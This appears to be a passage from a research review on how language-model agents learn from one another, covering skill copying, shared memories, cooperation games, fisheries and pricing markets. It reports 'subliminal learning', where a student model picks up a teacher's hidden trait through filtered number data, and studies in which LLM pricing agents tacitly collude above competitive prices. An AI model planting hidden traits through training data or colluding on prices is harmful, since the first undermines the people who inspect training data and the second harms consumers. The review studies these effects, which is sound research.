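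The timing of copying also mattered. GLM's agents had copied mostly in early rounds, which suggested that early copying might explain their faster start. To test this, the researchers required each agent to copy exactly four times, either within the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. With copying spread out, GLM finished 2.4 points higher than with early copying and 3.0 points higher than solo learners. GPT-OSS showed a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction. When GLM agents copied early, their peers had had less time to produce useful skills, and 21% of the copied skills were still the original file, compared with 4% when copying was spread out.

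A simple rule for deciding when to copy worked at least as well. One version of the rule used peers' scores to choose a source, and another chose at random. Agents following either version used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than agents that ran a full search alone, and their final accuracy was within about one percentage point. With equal token use, GLM agents that chose sources at random were 1.6 points more accurate than agents that searched alone. This is the study's clearest sign that copying can improve learning for a given number of tokens, but it was the only significant result among four comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

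Choosing sources by score was not clearly better than choosing them at random, perhaps because copying had already made the peers' skills almost equally good. All the models in the study are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may be better at deciding when to copy.

### Who pays for what is in a shared memory

Developers have built many systems in which agents share a memory, and they report gains from most of them. *MemCo* (2026) lists several, including G-Memory for agents in one team and Agent KB for agents built with different software. To compare these systems' results with those of Jha and colleagues, a reader needs to know what the agents without the shared memory could do and whether the reported cost includes the search that filled the memory.

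The measured benefit of having peers depends heavily on the comparison group. In one side experiment, Jha and colleagues gave agents eight written procedures for a scheduling task. Agents with peers did better than solo agents that had only their starting procedure, but most of this advantage disappeared once solo agents could obtain all eight procedures on their own.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, found the same pattern in ShareMem, a system that lets several users' agents share procedures. In a web navigation test with 20 simulated users, they varied how often an agent's own memory already covered the website it was working on.

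| Own memory covers the website | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 4.1 |
| 50% of the time | 1.3 |
| 99% of the time | −0.1 |

Sharing helps agents that lack relevant experience, but it helps less as they gain their own. The quality of the shared experience also matters. When Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations in the test's memory with agents' own attempts, the success rate fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. They caution that this does not prove private memory is more robust, because private memory held no experience of the same websites to begin with.

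Copying from someone with different goals also caused errors. ShareMem shares procedures, such as how to book a flight, but keeps each user's preferences, such as which seat to choose, private. In a version that shared preferences too, some agents applied another user's preferences, even though the entries were labelled and the agents were told not to.

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a larger store, where more than 30 different agents contributed records of tasks they had solved. Access to the store raised the share of simulated household tasks that agents completed from 47% to 55%, and a better method of selecting records raised it to 64%. On a harder test of web navigation, success rose from 18% to 20%. Two models tested separately used 11–34% fewer tokens per solved task.

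These savings count only the tokens used by agents that drew on the store, not the tokens used to fill it. GPT-OSS-20B needed about 118,000 tokens per solved household task without the store and 79,000 with it. The researchers had also run this model on the training tasks to help fill the store. If it attempted all 3,553 of them at its usual 30,000 or so tokens per attempt, those attempts alone used about 106 million tokens. By a rough estimate, the model would have to solve about 2,700 more tasks with the store to save that many tokens, roughly 24 times as many as it solved in the test.

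The calculation understates the store's net benefit if agents fill it with work they would have done anyway, because every later use of those records is then a gain. But this again raises Rogers's question of whether agents will keep exploring once they can look up answers. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because while the store was growing, every contributor had to attempt its task without help first. This guaranteed the independent search that the agents in the study by Jha and colleagues tended to give up.

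The variety of records in the store was valuable. Three contributors had supplied 98.6% of the household records, but almost a third of the household records that agents retrieved came from the other 31. Agents also benefited about as much from the records of weaker agents as from those of stronger ones. A system that kept only the top performer's records would have lost the useful records from other agents.

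ShareMem's accuracy tests likewise do not measure all the resources that search requires. Hu and colleagues compare the tokens needed for different ways of writing the shared memory, and they give agents with private and shared memory the same number of entries to read. But the demonstrations in the web navigation test came from people, so no agent had to find them. These studies are good evidence that existing experience can help other agents, but they don't establish that a group with a shared memory learns more than independent agents with the same total budget.

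### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Agents that copy a skill file can read what they are copying, but a model that trains on another model's outputs may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and co-authors called this effect "subliminal learning" in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and examines when the effect occurs.

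The experiment has four steps:

- Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of random numbers.
- They discard every answer that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers.
- They train a "student", the same model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences.
- They ask the student for its favourite animal.

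After training only on numbers, the student sometimes names the teacher's animal much more often than before. Cloud and co-authors found this reliably in several OpenAI models and less consistently in open-weight models. One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and that training the student to match those numbers shifts its other preferences too. Simon Schrodi and co-authors found that the effect depends on the few places where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers, and that it disappeared when they excluded those places from training.

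Nief and colleagues found that the effect in public models is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, and the best size differed between animals.

It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 9% of its answers. After training with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, one student named wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 1% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. Testing such a student with only one prompt could therefore miss a strong bias.

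These results make it less likely that hidden traits spread easily between models, but they do not rule it out. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same conditions explain the stronger effects seen in models trained with it. They also mostly studied harmless preferences, such as favourite animals.

Subliminal learning differs from imitate-the-best because the student does not compare payoffs. The student can acquire a trait that never helped the teacher, and removing suspicious text from the data does not prevent this. If many models trained on one model's outputs, they could also become more alike and explore less. The experiments do not test this, since they follow traits from a teacher to a student, not through a population whose members keep learning from each other.

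## Language-model populations that pass on strategies in games

Researchers have also tracked how strategies spread through populations of language-model agents in games where one agent can gain at another's expense. The results are hard to interpret because the models' training data includes text about cooperation, fisheries and price wars, so an agent's behaviour may reflect either its training or what happened in the game.

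### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve agents play a giving game. Each agent starts with 10 units. Every round, the program pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so a donor cannot expect repayment from the recipient. But the donor sees what share of its resources the recipient last gave away, what that agent's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. Agents can therefore reward generosity in others. After twelve rounds, the average agent would have 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything.

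The six richest agents then survive, and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and final scores, then writes its own strategy by modifying theirs. The process continues for ten generations. Rank determines which agents survive, as in imitate-the-best, but the new agents can change what they inherit.

Selection by rank, on its own, favours stingy agents. An agent that gives 1 unit loses 1 and raises the average of the other eleven by 0.18, so it loses 1.18 units relative to their average. Generosity can spread through selection only if other agents give generous ones enough extra to make up for this loss.

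Over the generations of the experiment, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average, those using GPT-4o became slightly poorer, and those using Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. The Claude groups learned to cooperate in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50–54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

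In another version, donors could also spend resources to punish a recipient, who lost twice that amount. With this option, Claude's groups ended up richer, Gemini's poorer and GPT-4o's about the same. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters. Claude agents did so in only 0.06%, or about four of the 7,200 encounters in five runs, so punishment itself can hardly explain the gain in their groups. The warning in the prompt that others might punish them may have been enough to make them more generous, but with only five runs the gain could also be due to chance.

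The way new agents rewrote the advice they read may also explain some of the differences between models. In each model's best run, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude's groups might have become more generous even if the program had chosen the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule this out.

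### Choosing the survivors at random

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a different task. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, answered an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. In two markets, agents earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 for each token written. In both, when an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude write a variation of its prompt, and gave that to a new agent. A third version had no payments, and in each round the program replaced two random agents with varied copies of other random agents.

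| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the last row, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. That rise was not statistically significant with ten runs per version, but it suggests that selection did not cause all of the 57-point rise in the first market. Subtracting 29 points from the change in each market leaves a gain of 28 points from the fines and a loss of 56 points from the token charge. The estimated effect of selection is then about half as large in the first market and about twice as large in the second. The correction is rough because the random version replaced almost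 three times as many agents per round as the market with fines, which gave rewriting more chances to change the prompts.

The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could learn from its own experience. One agent's answer also did not affect another's earnings, so the spite effect could not arise. Running the giving game with survivors chosen at random would show how much of the rise in generosity among Claude agents came from how they rewrote advice.

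### Newer models in groups of 4 and 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by having the models write all their strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for three games and turned them into short computer programs. The instructions used words such as "altruistic" for half of the strategies and "selfish" for the other half. In the simulation, 512 users each chose a model and one of these two attitudes. After each generation, every user compared payoffs with another user picked at random and might copy that user's choices under the Fermi rule. Anyone who switched received a new program from the matching set.

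The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Altruistic users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Altruistic users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

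Random changes favoured neither attitude, so about half of the users would have been altruistic if payoffs had played no part. Copying pushed the altruistic share below half in every case except the shared-resource game with groups of four. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes happen to consist entirely of altruists, who then earn more than users in other groups. Group size also affects incentives in the public goods game, where each unit contributed returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

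In this simulation, each model's training shaped the strategies it wrote, and payoff-based copying determined which of them spread. In large groups, 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game used selfish strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini.

Vallinder and Hughes later co-wrote *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), it found that prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals but remained cooperative when it acted on groups. But cooperation persisted under individual selection in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, where 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks while a program copied and mutated their prompts for 100 generations. GPT-4o had done badly in the giving game, where agents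 never met the same partner twice and so could not repay each other directly.

### Fishing without knowing the payoffs

In the experiments described so far, a program selected which strategies to copy. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, left this choice to the agents. They simulated a shared lake where the fish population regrows between rounds. Agents choose how hard to fish, must eat a fixed amount each round, and can give up some of their payoff to punish others. Nobody tells them how their choices affect their payoffs.

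Gupta and colleagues first tested the simulation with simple rule-based agents. Each of these agents compares its payoff with a random peer's and sometimes copies the peer's whole strategy, following a version of the Fermi rule. Language-model agents instead read about a few peers' recent actions and results and decide how to use this information. They also propose fishing rules and vote on them, and the program announces the winning rule to all agents. A language-model agent can therefore respond to its own results, its peers' results or a stated norm.

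The lake regrew fastest when it was half full. At that level, agents could take up to 5% of its capacity each round without shrinking the stock in the harsh environment, and up to 15% in the rich one. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed, so agents could fail by fishing too little as well as too much. Each agent began with a short principle that was either altruistic, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish.

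In the harsh environment, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models usually collapsed early either way. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than any other model and often reached the 50-round limit. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds whatever principle they started with. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they fished too little.

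Gupta and colleagues then removed the peer information, the voting, or both for three of the models. These tests and the full version totaled 720 runs.

| What agents could use besides their own results | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 |
| Peers' results | 17.6 |
| A rule chosen by vote | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0. Agents that voted seem to have survived longer when they could not see their peers' results. Gupta and colleagues suggest that copying short-term winners can destabilise a group, especially one that starts out selfish. This matches the theory of imitation, because the agent that catches the most fish looks the most successful until the fish run out. But voting did not help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds on average, while the other two models lasted 32.3.

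The differences between models may well come from their training. Models from the same company tended to write similar norms, and the principle an agent started with mattered less than which model it used. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoff formula partly to stop models from recalling a known strategy, but a model can still recognise a fishery and recommend restraint without learning anything from the game. Training is less likely to explain the differences in the table, because the same three models took part in every version.

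### Contributing when there is nothing to protect

Huynh and colleagues tested more directly whether cooperative agents respond to their situation. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability.

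If the probability is zero, contributing only loses money. The table shows how much each model contributed in groups of six copies of itself.

| Model | Risk of 10% or 90% | No risk | No risk, told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
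| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed about as much when missing the target carried no risk as when it did. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, by contrast, groups of people met the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%. The models seem to contribute by default, though a clear statement of the goal was enough to eliminate most of three models' contributions at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping the money would pay more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly for each level of risk. They still contributed nearly the same amounts at every level, so a failure to understand the game does not fully explain their behavior.

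The agents responded to their partners' behaviour. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who all gave the same fixed amount, either 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. With partners who always gave 0 or always gave 4, the best choice was to give nothing, but no model did so consistently. Once further contributions could no longer affect the outcome, Claude, Gemini and GPT gave almost nothing more, while Qwen and Grok gave another 8 to 16 units per game.

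Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if users copied each other under the Fermi rule, though no agent copied another in the games themselves. In a population of six, all playing at one table, Qwen did best because it often gave nothing in the last round. If the risk is 90% and everyone else gives an equal share, a player that keeps its last 2 units leaves the pool at 118, short of the target. Its expected payoff falls from 20 to 2.2, but the others' fall from 20 to 2.0, so it finishes ahead through the same spite effect described earlier. With this kind of selection, groups reached the target in 47% of games at a risk of 90%, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random.

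In a population of 30, players also compare themselves with players in other groups, which may have reached the target. At moderate and high risk, Gemini did best in this setting, usually by giving exactly its equal share. The change occurred in populations as small as seven or eight players. The result depends on which models take part, and the winners also changed when selection was weak.

### Sellers that read their own price history

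In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent saw both sellers' prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It did not see its rival's profits, so it could not follow imitate-the-best and had to learn from its own.

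All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One prompt added that they should not undermine profitability, and another added that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level, and the first led to profits close to a monopolist's. The Q-learners had needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices, so the language models must have learned much of what they needed in training.

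To test whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. The notes therefore influenced prices, but the test does not show why agents wrote about avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues do not settle what in the training causes this, though they suggest that the training data may include research on collusion.

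The main result also held with GPT-5.2, but other models can behave differently. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices were above the Nash level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second, where the average price was below that level. The market and prompts were unchanged, so the lower prices probably reflect differences between the models. Garra also found that charging agents expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the Nash level under the first prompt, while a warning in the prompt had a smaller effect.

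### What sellers can see of each other

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how much sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 knew about their rivals' past prices. Two sellers with equal access to this information, both told to consider the long run, charged 22% more than the Nash price. When one seller had less access, the markup fell to 7%, which fits the theory that a seller cannot punish a price cut it does not see. Two sellers told to care only about the short run charged roughly the Nash price, so the model did not simply charge high prices by default.

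In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues compared two ways of using language models to set prices in a market where buyers always choose the cheaper seller. Agents that set a new price every period from a full history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. The second group also chose probabilities for a range of prices instead of a single price. Because the groups differed in several ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of information about rivals.

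Language models have played Cournot markets too. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a model facing a firm that always played its Nash strategy tried various quantities before settling near the Nash quantity. Prices also ended near the Nash level when the rival always played a best response, but gradually rose above it when two language models faced each other. The model was evidently responding to results, since a model with a fixed habit of holding back output would have done so against all three rivals.

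Keppo and colleagues varied access to rivals' prices, but not to rivals' profits. No one appears to have run a language-model version of the Berlin experiment, in which some firms see their rivals' profits and others do not.

### How to separate experience from training

Recording a model's choices before it has any experience of the game is a useful check for existing preferences. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, studied groups of 16 agents that earned points when neighbours chose the same letter out of ten. They first asked the model for a letter 2,000 times without giving it any history, and it chose all ten about equally often. An existing preference for a letter is therefore unlikely to explain why groups later agreed on it. A rule of predicting the partner's choice fitted the agents' choices better than a rule of repeating whatever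 had earned points.

This check is less conclusive for prices or fishing, where a model is likely to favor certain actions before it starts. It also misses habits that appear only later in a game, such as Qwen's tendency to stop contributing in the last round. A stronger control would give agents a history that looks the same but contains no information about which action earned more.

In the four-firm market, for example, a firm that moves from 19.8 to 24.75 earns 367.5 while the others earn 294.0. A researcher could show one group of agents the true record and another group the same quantities with the profits shuffled, so that the 367.5 often appears beside 19.8. The prompts would have the same length and wording, and the agents would have had the same training. If agents copy the highest earner, those with the true record should increase output more. The effect of the profit information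 is then

(final output − first output) with true profits − (final output − first output) with shuffled profits.

If both groups change equally, the change could come from a general tendency of the model or a reaction to the quantities, but not from the link between quantities and profits. Other groups could see only their own results, or the results of firms in the same position in separate markets. Theory predicts that output will move towards 24.75 if agents copy their rivals and towards 19.8 if they copy their counterparts in separate markets.

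When strategies pass from one generation to the next, the matching control is to choose survivors at random while keeping the rewriting instructions the same. In both cases, the comparison measures how much payoffs changed the agents' behaviour. It cannot show that the agents learned during the game how to use payoffs, because a model may have learned in training to copy the highest earner.
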